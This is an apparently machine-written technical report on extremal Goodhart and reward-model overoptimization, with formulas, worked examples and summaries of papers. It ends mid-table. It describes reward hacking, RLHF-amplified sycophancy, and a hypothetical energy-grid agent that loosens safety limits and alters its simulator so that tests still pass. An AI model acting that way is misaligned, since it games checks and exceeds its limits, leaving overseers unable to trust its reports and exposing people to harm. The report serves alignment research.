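# Extremal Goodhart: when a proxy objective fails only under stronger optimization than training applied

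## Proxies, Goodhart's law and the measurement of optimization strength

Extremal Goodhart is one way a proxy for a goal can fail. Someone picks a measurable quantity that tends to correlate with what they want, selects hard for high values of it, and reaches outcomes where the two no longer correlate. The name comes from Goodhart's law in economics. In AI safety, the proxy is often a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers how to score any answer.

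*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which a reward model is trained on data where the longer answer is always better. The model learns to score longer answers higher, which is correct within that data. A search for high-scoring answers then finds longer and longer ones. At some length that the data never contained, extra words stop improving the answer, but the score keeps rising. The same researchers had seen optimized language models write very long answers where people would have wanted a short one.

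Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how answer length relates to reward model scores, using three datasets of preferences. The longer answer was preferred in only 55.7% to 63.1% of pairs, but the scores of reward models trained on those pairs correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. On WebGPT, the one of the three that contains human judgements of long answers to questions, optimizing a language model for the score increased its average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). Only 2% of the gain in score remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length. The answers may still have improved a little, since language models standing in for human judges chose them over the original model's answers 58% of the time. But a language model rewarded for length alone reached 56%.

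Reward models still have length bias, but not all of them favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on right and wrong answers to school mathematics problems, with some of the right answers padded to nearly three times their length. The padding affected all five. An older model favoured the padded answers, but several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for length, scored them too low. As a result, a short wrong answer could beat a long right one. When *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) penalized length during training, answers got shorter, but the language model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

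What the designer wants, here good answers, is the true objective, written G in formulas. The score is the proxy, M, the measurable stand-in that the optimizer actually works on. In the usual set-up for a reward model, the Bradley–Terry model, the scores of two answers fix the probability that a person prefers the first:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp M(y₁) / (exp M(y₁) + exp M(y₂))

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts M until these probabilities fit the pairs that people judged. Scores for answers unlike any in those pairs are extrapolations.

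Human judgement is expensive, so researchers who want to track G during optimization often replace it with a gold reward, which is the score from a large, fixed reward model. The same model supplies the labels for a smaller proxy, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Overoptimization is the regime in which more optimization still raises the proxy but lowers the true objective. Reward hacking means obtaining a high proxy reward by exploiting flaws in the proxy instead of doing the intended task.

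### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The British economist Charles Goodhart made the general point in 1975, in a paper on monetary policy reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). The UK's monetary authorities had adopted a new approach in 1971, and he called the experience of operating it troublesome. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase, and neither version gives a mechanism.

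Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four. They start from a regulator who cares about G but can only see M, and who therefore admits only those states of the world where M reaches some threshold c. The higher the threshold, the stronger the selection. The mechanisms are these:

- Regressional Goodhart: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its error. Height helps in basketball, but the best player in 2018 was only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably be worse.
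- Extremal Goodhart: selection moves outcomes into a region where the observed relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, at 8'11" the tallest person on record, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk, so he would have struggled to play at all.
- Causal Goodhart: proxy and goal are correlated, but the proxy does not cause the goal, so pushing on the proxy leaves the goal where it was. Someone who wants to be taller notices that good players are tall and takes up basketball.
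- Adversarial Goodhart: another agent, with different goals, finds out about the proxy and games it. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

The basketball examples come from *New paper* (2018), a post in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, announced the work.

Regressional and extremal Goodhart both arise from selection alone and are easy to confuse. Suppose that M is G plus independent noise, with both parts normally distributed. Then, as Gao and colleagues show, each extra point of M comes with an average of Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)) extra points of G, or half a point if the variances are equal. The designer gets less than the score suggests, but more optimization still helps at every strength. Under extremal Goodhart, a higher M can come with a lower G past some point. Good results at moderate strength may then be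 followed by bad ones at high strength, which is why this report focuses on extremal Goodhart.

Real failures can be hard to classify, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that the mechanisms often occur together. For example, if good answers are long because they are informative, and a language model learns to pad its answers, Gao and colleagues would count the result as causal Goodhart, because length and quality share a cause and adding length alone does not improve quality.

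### Measuring optimization strength

Claiming that a proxy fails only under stronger optimization requires a measure of optimization strength. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, this measure is the threshold c. For a language model, the starting point is the reference distribution, which assigns a probability to each answer the model might give to a prompt before optimization. Optimization replaces this with a distribution that favours high values of M. Optimization strength is in this sense a shift variable, meaning that its value changes the distribution that outcomes come from.

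The standard measure of the shift is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the optimized distribution π and the reference distribution π_ref:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over answers y from π, of log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The KL divergence is found by drawing answers from the optimized model, calculating how many times likelier each has become, and averaging the logarithms of those ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An OpenAI post on measuring Goodhart's law describes a special case in which optimizing consists of redrawing until an answer lands in some chosen subset. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of that subset's original probability. Keeping only the best tenth of answers therefore comes to about 2.3 nats, and 10 nats means keeping about one answer in 22,000.

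Best-of-n is the simplest optimizer, and one can work out its KL divergence on paper. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, define it as follows:

1. Draw n independent answers to the same prompt from the reference model.
2. Score each of them with the proxy.
3. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the rest.

With n = 1 nothing changes. For larger n, describe each answer by its rank u, the share of reference answers that score below it. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n of them do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. That density is also the factor by which answers of rank u have become likelier. Averaging its logarithm gives log n, plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and under best-of-n the average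 of log u is −1/n. Hence

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chance that the chosen answer outscores one fresh draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.998% |

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves the formula for the last column, n/(n + 1). KL rises slowly with n. Going from 5.9 to 10 nats takes sixty times as many samples, so best-of-n suits small amounts of optimization.

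The KL formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami and colleagues point out. Its derivation treats ranks as continuous, which is approximately true only when the same answer is unlikely to be sampled twice. In their example of a model with two equally likely outputs, the KL divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n gets. For ordinary text, where any particular long answer has a tiny probability, *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* puts the true value almost at the bound.

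Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers. Exponential tilting uses the scores themselves, multiplying each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its score:

π_λ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( λ M(y) )

At λ = 0 the tilted distribution is the reference distribution. For an answer that scores one point above another, tilting multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by 2.7 at λ = 1 and by 20 at λ = 3. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value of λ means little without the proxy's scale. If the reference scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, tilting raises the average score by λ and the KL divergence is λ²/2. A divergence of ten nats then corresponds to a λ of about 4.5.

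Few people sample from a tilted distribution directly. It matters because of its connection with reinforcement learning, the usual way to optimize a language model hard. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become likelier. The next round starts from the adjusted model, so the drift can accumulate well beyond what sampling from the original would reach. Developers often subtract a KL penalty with a coefficient β, so that training maximizes

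average of M(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The exact solution to this problem is the tilted distribution with λ = 1/β, so a small β means strong optimization. Training that goes on long enough should settle near the strength that β sets. In practice, β gives rough control over optimization strength. When Singhal and colleagues tripled it from 0.04 to 0.12, the average WebGPT answer was 120 tokens long instead of 230.

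Without the penalty, nothing in the objective keeps the model near its starting point. The ideal solution puts all probability on the top-scoring answers, and the optimization strength reached depends on when the developers stop training. PPO restrains each update, which slows the drift but doesn't cap it. The OpenAI researchers, writing when GPT-3 was their example of a model to align, reported that reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to reach 10 nats, though the researchers doubted that a nat from one method is equivalent to a nat from the other.

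When KL divergence has not been measured, the number of training steps and model size can serve as cruder measures of optimization strength. The number of steps orders the checkpoints of a single run, but the drift per step varies with the learning rate and other settings, and can change within a run. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Model size is an even more indirect measure, since it relies on the guess that a larger model finds high-scoring outputs that a smaller one would miss.

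### The training range and the question in dispute

The training range consists of the optimization strengths at which the designer fitted the proxy or checked it against the true objective. Suppose a team fits a reward model to the reference model's answers, then compares its scores with human judgements at best-of-64. The training range then runs from 0 to about 3.2 nats. If reinforcement learning later takes the language model to 10 nats, the team is relying on the relation between the proxy M and the true objective G at strengths it did not check.

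Collecting more reference answers is of limited help. The WebGPT dataset contains about 19,600 comparisons, or about 39,000 answers. Even if all of these had come from the reference model, the expected number ranking in the top 1/60,000 for their prompts would be less than one, and best-of-60,000 selects answers from roughly that range. Lamparth and colleagues describe the same difficulty in current practice as a gap between measurement and optimization, in which developers check a reward model on one distribution of answers and training then exploits it on another.

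On one view, agreement between a proxy and the true objective at tested optimization strengths may show very little about untested ones, because the proxy can match the true objective throughout the training range and fail only beyond it, with no earlier sign. Others expect the two to diverge gradually, so that careful measurement at low strength catches the divergence early and may even predict its course. A third view is that there is no general answer, because the outcome depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed, especially how common very large errors are.

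## The case that a proxy can fail only beyond the optimization strength seen in training

Stronger optimization favours outcomes that hardly ever occurred in the training range. People who think a failure can stay hidden argue that the outcomes seen in training may give no sign of what these rare ones are like. MIRI argues that extreme proxy values are so rare among ordinary outcomes that every outcome with one could be bad and the overall correlation between the proxy and the goal would hardly change.

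### Neglected terms and changes of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two forms. In what they call model insufficiency, one relationship between proxy and goal holds everywhere, but the designer works with a simplified version of it. They write the proxy in a state of the world s as

M = G(s) + G′(s)

where G′ is the error that the simplification leaves behind. Someone might fit a low-degree polynomial, for example, because the higher-order terms are tiny over the range observed. Selecting for high M then leads to states where those terms are large. Manheim and Garrabrant think this usually happens because people model a complex system from observations made before anyone optimized it.

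The other form is a change of regime, where the relationship itself differs from one region to another:

G = M + u, if M ≤ a
G = M + v, if M > a

Here u and v are different offsets. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, an instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, which changes the link between measured wind speed and damage. In another, the relation between height and wind speed changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, so even a relation learned accurately near the ground no longer holds there. Robert Wadlow's height is arguably another example, since a disorder caused it rather than ordinary growth.

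A neglected term is small in the training range, but enough careful measurement may detect it. An offset that applies only above a has no effect on any outcome below a, so a designer can get the relation below a exactly right and still know nothing about v. Change of regime is therefore the stronger case for hidden failure.

### Why weak optimization may show nothing

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) state the claim most directly in *Embedded Agency*. Their paper surveys the problems of building an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, including how to hand over a goal to a more capable successor. They argue that a proxy may show no breakdown under weak optimization, but that strong enough optimization can enter "a very different domain". They worry that the optimizer's behaviour can change sharply, "often with little or no warning".

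They relate the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation (estimating values among measured points) and extrapolation (estimating values beyond them). Under regressional Goodhart, the designer can learn from existing data how noisy the proxy is and lower high scores to match, whereas under extremal Goodhart the right correction depends on a region where there are no data.

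One Bayesian reply is that the designer could assign some probability in advance to failures that nobody has seen, and distrust extreme scores accordingly. Demski and Garrabrant accept that this works in principle if the designer's probability distribution reflects the possible risks well enough, but they doubt that anyone has such a distribution. A powerful search would select proposals that look good under the designer's distribution, so it would tend to find the cases where the distribution is wrong. They think human judgement would fail under the same conditions.

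Demski and Garrabrant also suggest that the four mechanisms tend to appear in order as optimization gets stronger: regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. A team that has corrected for noise at low strength may therefore believe it has dealt with Goodhart's law when it has handled only the part that appears early. They offer the order as a rough tendency and report no experiments to support it.

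### Optimization strength as a shift variable

Exponential tilting allows a more exact version of the argument. Let p₀ be the reference distribution over outcomes x, and p_λ the tilted one: p₀(x) · exp( λ M(x) ), divided by a constant Z(λ) that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see how the average of G responds to a little more optimization, take logarithms and differentiate with respect to λ. The derivative of λM(x) is M(x), and the derivative of log Z(λ) is the current average of M. So the probability of each outcome changes at the rate

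d p_λ(x) / dλ = p_λ(x) · ( M(x) − E_λ[M] )

Outcomes that score above the current average become likelier, and those below it become less likely. Multiplying by G(x) and summing over outcomes gives

d E_λ[G] / dλ = E_λ[ G · (M − E_λ[M]) ] = Cov_λ(M, G)

More optimization improves the true objective G as long as G and the proxy score M have positive covariance across the outcomes the system currently produces, meaning that higher-scoring outcomes also tend to be better. The total gain in G from 0 to λ is the integral of this covariance over that range. If we replace G with M, the covariance becomes the variance of M, which is never negative, so the average proxy score cannot fall as optimization increases.

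*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) contains the same derivative, along with an approximation for weak tilting: the KL divergence is about ½λ² times the variance of M under the reference distribution. Combining the two gives the early gain in G:

gain ≈ corr₀(M, G) · sd₀(G) · √(2 · KL)

Here corr₀ is the correlation between M and G, and sd₀(G) is the standard deviation of G, both under the reference distribution. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, half a nat of optimization raises G by about half a standard deviation. Two proxies with the same reference correlation look alike under weak optimization, even if one fails badly under stronger optimization.

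Measurements up to the training strength determine the covariance at those strengths but, if they are finite in number, not at higher strengths. Tilting only reweights outcomes that already have some probability, so a designer who knew G for every possible outcome could calculate the whole curve without optimizing. With a finite sample, however, the calculation for large λ puts nearly all the weight on a handful of the highest-scoring outcomes, or on outcomes missing from the sample.

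### A failure that a thousand samples would miss

Suppose that x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the proxy is M = x. The true objective equals the proxy up to 5 and drops by 20 above it:

G = x, if x ≤ 5
G = x − 20, if x > 5

This is Manheim and Garrabrant's change of regime with a = 5, u = 0 and v = −20. In the reference distribution, x exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million draws, and the correlation between M and G is 0.9999. Tilting moves the mean of x to λ and leaves the standard deviation at 1. The average of G is then

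E_λ[G] = λ − 20 · Φ(λ − 5)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

For comparison, the proxy in the next example is again M = x, but it omits the small cubic term in G = x − 0.02x³, so E_λ[G] = λ − 0.02(λ³ + 3λ). At x = 1, that term lowers G by only 2%.

| λ | KL (nats) | Average G, threshold | Cov(M, G), threshold | Failures expected in 1,000 samples, threshold | Average G, cubic | Cov(M, G), cubic |
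|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.000 | 1.00 | 0.0003 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.973 | 0.91 | 1.35 | 1.72 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.545 | −0.08 | 23 | 2.28 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.827 | −3.84 | 159 | 2.48 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 12.5 | −5.000 | −6.98 | 500 | 2.20 | −0.56 |

A team that stops at λ = 1 and checks 1,000 outcomes has about a 3% chance of seeing even one failure. It would need about 95,000 outcomes for a 95% chance. The team couldn't detect the threshold from the average of G either, because the threshold lowers it by only 0.0006, and the standard error from 1,000 outcomes is about 0.03. The team therefore can't reliably tell whether the threshold exists or G equals x everywhere, but at λ = 5 the average of G is −5 with the threshold and +5 without it.

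The cubic term is much easier to find. At λ = 1 it already lowers the average of G by 0.08. If the team compares M and G for each of its 1,000 outcomes, that gap is about sixteen times its standard error. The covariance also falls at every step in the table, so the team could see the trend and perhaps fit the missing term.

Selection magnifies an error this rare. A quantilizer, for example, draws at random from the top fraction f of a trusted distribution. Demski and Garrabrant note that if the proxy overestimates G by c on average across that distribution, the average overestimate after selection is at most c/f. With the threshold, c is 0.000006, far too small to measure. Selecting the top thousandth could raise the average overestimate to at most 0.006, but selecting the top 1 in 3.5 million raises it to the full 20 points, the most the bound allows.

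Failures in the threshold example are easier to detect at λ = 2, where 1,000 outcomes have a 74% chance of including at least one. A loss of 20 points would be hard to miss if someone checked each outcome. The average of G keeps rising until λ is about 2.96, so a team that increased λ in small steps and checked individual outcomes would probably get a warning before optimization became harmful, while a team that went straight from λ = 1 to λ = 4 would not.

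That margin shrinks when failures are more severe. If outcomes above 5 lose 1,000 points instead of 20, the average of G peaks at λ = 1.54, where 1,000 samples contain an average of 0.27 failures. A team testing 1,000 samples at that strength would see no failures about three-quarters of the time. At λ = 3, the true average would be about −20. Rare, severe failures can therefore make the average of G start to fall before a sample of ordinary size is likely to contain one.

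*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) finds that the sign of an effect can also reverse as optimization gets stronger. The paper studies how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects sycophancy, meaning agreement with a false belief that the user's prompt conveys. Under weak tilting, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under strong tilting, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh the average and make sycophancy rise even where it fell under weak tilting.

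Suppose half of the reference answers agree with the user. Correcting answers all score 0, and agreeing answers score −1, except for one in a thousand, which scores 5. The share of agreeing answers falls from 50% to 34% at λ = 1, then rises to 67% at λ = 1.5 and 96% at λ = 2. Someone who tracked only this share up to λ = 1 would conclude that optimization was reducing sycophancy. Reading the answers would give them a better chance of noticing the problem, because the high-scoring agreeing answers already make up about a tenth of all answers at λ = 1.

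### Goals that leave something out

These examples put the failure in by hand. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, instead derive it from an incomplete goal and limited resources. Their model works as follows:

1. A state of the world has L attributes, and the designer's utility increases with each of them.
2. A resource constraint limits which combinations are feasible. Each attribute uses up some of the resource and has a lowest possible value.
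3. The proxy depends on fewer than L attributes and increases with each attribute it includes.
4. The system improves the proxy step by step and eventually pushes it as high as the constraint allows.

If this process settles at some final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could reduce an omitted attribute a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

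Whether this does overall harm depends on the problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it infeasible or undesirable. The second is that at least one attribute omitted from the proxy can fall far enough. They show that the first condition holds if, among other things, an attribute brings less extra utility per unit of resources as it grows.

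Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. In their simulation, utility first rises, then levels off and falls. It eventually falls whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

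An example with made-up starting values shows why. Revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, for a utility of 18.8. Moving resources towards the proxy until all four stand at 5 raises utility to its maximum of 20. When revenue and engagement reach 7, the other two have fallen to 1 and utility is 16. At the proxy's maximum, revenue and engagement are about 7.07, the other two are at zero, and utility is 14.1, lower than at the start.

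Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that any small enough increase in the proxy increases utility, provided that the proxy contains the attributes that currently yield the most utility for the resources they use and the system doesn't waste resources. The same proxy can therefore be guaranteed to help near the starting point and to cause harm in the long run, so a designer who tested it only near the start would have seen it work.

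Someone could still observe the decline in this model, because utility changes continuously and the omitted attributes lose resources as those in the proxy gain them. The theorem covers the case where nobody intervenes, but in the part of the paper on remedies, a person checks the state at regular intervals and can change the proxy or switch the system off.

### Proxies that carry too little information

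In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a proxy must contain to stay safe at unlimited optimization strength. They study consequentialist objectives, meaning reward functions that depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about. The designer fixes the proxy in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

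Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of agent. The first knows nothing about its environment or about what people want. It is useless but mostly harmless, like a humanoid robot that falls over because its controller is untrained. V₀ is the best expected true reward such an agent can achieve. The second agent is extremely capable but maximizes a reward function chosen without any information about what people want, so it may rearrange the world in pursuit of something meaningless. V̄ is the best expected true reward from maximizing such a function. Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is well above it. They count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two.

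Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must carry about the true reward:

bits required ≥ (1 / p) · d( V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2 )

- p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face.
- σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes the best of the uninformed reward functions.
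- d is the KL divergence between two coin flips with the given probabilities of heads. It grows as the second probability approaches zero.

The division by p is needed because the agent may be unable to reach a given good outcome. If it probably can't, the proxy has to identify about 1/p good outcomes before one of them is likely to be attainable.

For example, if V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001 and p = one in a billion, then d is about 4 bits and the bound is 4 billion bits. That is only half a gigabyte, but a person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so preference data alone would have to include at least 4 billion comparisons, about 200,000 times as many as WebGPT contains. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for a coding agent, where specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and a safe proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

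The theorem assumes that true rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Real preferences don't meet this assumption, and reward models are useful because they generalize. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and rewards are independent between groups. The bound has the same form, but p now refers to reaching any outcome in a group.

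How much this helps depends on the groups. If all the outcomes in a group are attainable or unattainable together, as Marklund and colleagues assume for their coding agent, p stays as small as before. If a group is broad enough that the agent can nearly always reach some outcome in it, p is close to 1 and the multiplier disappears. "The power stays on and nobody has tampered with the safety systems" might be such a group. The result is therefore strongest if preferences over outcomes have little structure that a proxy could capture.

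Their third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, limits the agent with a KL penalty that keeps it close to an uninformed starting policy, and λ again sets the optimization strength. However few bits the designer can communicate, there is some proxy and some λ at which the agent does better than V₀. This requires only the mild condition that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. A proxy with too little information can therefore be useful at one strength and catastrophic at unlimited strength, if the assumptions of the main theorem also hold. The theorem does not identify the useful strength or describe how performance changes in between.

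Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. It is rewarded for having few outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It also modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. The agent scores very well on both parts of the proxy while the risk of a major blackout grows. Marklund and colleagues add that designers can usually patch a failure like this once they know about it, but that the problem is difficult because so many possible failures have not been listed.

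A closely related model behaves quite differently. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, also treat outcomes as having independent rewards and ask what limited preference data can support. With rewards that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, they prove that no method can gain more than

σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pm) ) )

where K is the KL budget, m is the number of comparisons, and p is now the share of possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget no longer raises this ceiling. They also construct a proxy that stays within a constant factor of the ceiling for every K, however large, so in their construction the gain levels off without collapsing.

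The two models differ in what happens when the proxy no longer gives information about rewards. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, a choice made without that information gives an average result, the same as the reference policy. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, a capable agent with an uninformative goal does far worse than an agent that does nothing. The prediction of catastrophe depends on this difference between the two agents, which Marklund and colleagues argue for with examples but do not measure.

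### Possible failures and likely ones

These arguments show that a proxy can agree with the true objective throughout the training range and still fail beyond it. The threshold example is enough to show this, since its data fit a harmless world and a harmful one equally well. The arguments do not show how often real proxies resemble the harmful case. The covariance identity cannot settle that, because it also holds for good proxies.

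The post *Constructing Goodhart* takes up that question. It first argues that unrelated noise of roughly constant size, as in regressional Goodhart, does not make strong optimization harmful, so harm requires stronger assumptions. One such assumption is that the noise occasionally produces enormous errors. The post instead proposes trade-offs, as in the old story of Soviet factories that were judged on the number of nails they made and so made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

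Even then, the result depends on the starting point. A factory with a randomly chosen mould is as likely to be making nails too big as too small, so a push for more nails could improve both number and size. But according to the post, most real systems have probably already made the improvements that worsen no indicator, because nobody objects to those. Such a system can raise one indicator only by lowering another. Making more nails may still be worthwhile for a while if the factory was too perfectionist before, but continued pressure eventually makes things worse overall.

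A discussion below the post reduces this to two dimensions. Let the true objective be x + y and the proxy x, with the point (x, y) confined to a disc of radius 1. Over most of the disc, increasing x improves the objective. At the edge, increasing x further requires reducing y. The largest possible x gives an objective value of 1, while the best point on the edge gives 1.41.

Trade-offs like these are common, which is some reason to think that failure under strong optimization is likely, not just possible. They are also relatively easy to notice. At the edge of the disc, y falls as soon as x rises. The factory's nails get smaller from the first change of mould, well before its output loses value overall, so someone who measured the nails' size as well as their number would see them shrinking.

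A change of regime gives no such sign if training stays far enough below the optimization strength at which it occurs. Neither Manheim and Garrabrant nor Demski and Garrabrant estimate how often such changes occur. In practice, the failure would go unnoticed only if the designers also skipped the strengths at which bad outcomes first appear, tested too few outcomes there, or relied on a measurement that the system had learned to satisfy, like the tests in the energy grid example.

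## The case that divergence is gradual and visible early

It is an open question whether real proxies have thresholds past which they fail without warning. The best evidence comes from experiments that optimize language models against a reward model and track a gold reward, which stands in for the true objective. In many of them, the gold reward falls behind the proxy early, keeps rising for a while at a slowing rate, and then levels off or declines. If that pattern is general, a developer who measures the true objective as optimization gets stronger should see diminishing gains before optimization does any harm.

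Gao and colleagues ran the experiments that started this line of work, partly to predict how far developers can safely optimize against a learned model. They advise caution about extrapolating their curves and do not conclude that overoptimization is manageable. The optimistic interpretation of their results therefore goes further than they do.

### The experiment by Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues copied the set-up of InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that used human preferences to train GPT-3 models to follow instructions, but replaced the human judges with a reward model. The procedure was as follows:

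1. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of prompts.
2. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the answers, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and set aside 10% for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models on the other 90,000 comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
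4. They optimized the language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and recorded the gold reward as the KL divergence grew. The main PPO runs had no KL penalty.

They also shifted the scores so that the reference model's average was 0, and scaled the gold reward to a standard deviation of 1. A gold reward of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the reference model's average. As optimization increased, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

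This pattern holds for averages over many prompts, but the gold reward for a single prompt jumps around. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy reward at n = 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 100 it was an answer about a tornado, with a gold reward of −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it was one about a pothole, with 0.55. The average may be smooth partly because different prompts go wrong at different optimization strengths. Averaging would not smooth out a flaw that affected every prompt at the same strength.

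### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the average gold reward. They found that two formulas fit their results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the returns diminish. The researchers tried several formulas and kept those that fit and extrapolated best. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they say it probably fails near the origin. The alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

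Larger proxies withstood more optimization. For best-of-n, both coefficients, α and β, changed roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every proxy size, so only β varied. With both methods, β fell smoothly as the proxies got larger.

Gao and colleagues also found that, for a proxy with 12 million parameters, more comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, though the trends in α and β were less tidy than those for model size. Aouad and colleagues later fitted the best achievable gain to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and newer proxies. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Going through the same data four times made no difference to the gold reward, whereas four times as much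 new data improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues interpret α and β using Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would make the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall, so they attribute the gap between the proxy's slope and α to regressional Goodhart. They expect β to reflect mostly extremal Goodhart, as answers move out of the distribution on which the proxy was trained. The smaller β of larger proxies would then suggest that they are more robust to unfamiliar answers.

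They did not test this attribution directly, and they acknowledge that noise with a different distribution could also lower the gold reward. If they are right, though, extremal Goodhart set in gradually in these experiments, more like a small neglected term than a threshold. The β term lowers the gold reward at every distance d from the reference model under the best-of-n law, and at every d above 1 under the reinforcement learning law.

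### Where the peaks lie and how early the curves bend

Under the best-of-n law, R = αd − βd², which has slope α − 2βd. The slope reaches zero at

d* = α / (2β)

and the gold reward there is α²/(4β). Without the β term, the gold reward would follow the straight line αd. The β term puts it below that line by a fraction βd/α, which is 50% at the peak. At a quarter of the peak distance the shortfall is already 12.5%. Because the KL divergence is d², that point takes only a sixteenth of the KL divergence at the peak.

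Under the law for reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero at

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

and the gold reward there is βd*. There is no straight line to compare it with, since the slope at the origin is infinite. But the slope falls by 0.69β each time d doubles, so returns again diminish throughout.

| d, relative to the peak | KL, relative to the peak | Best-of-n: share of peak gain | Best-of-n: shortfall from αd | Reinforcement learning: share of peak gain |
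|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 44% | 12.5% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 25% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 96% | 60% | 98% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 100% | 61% |

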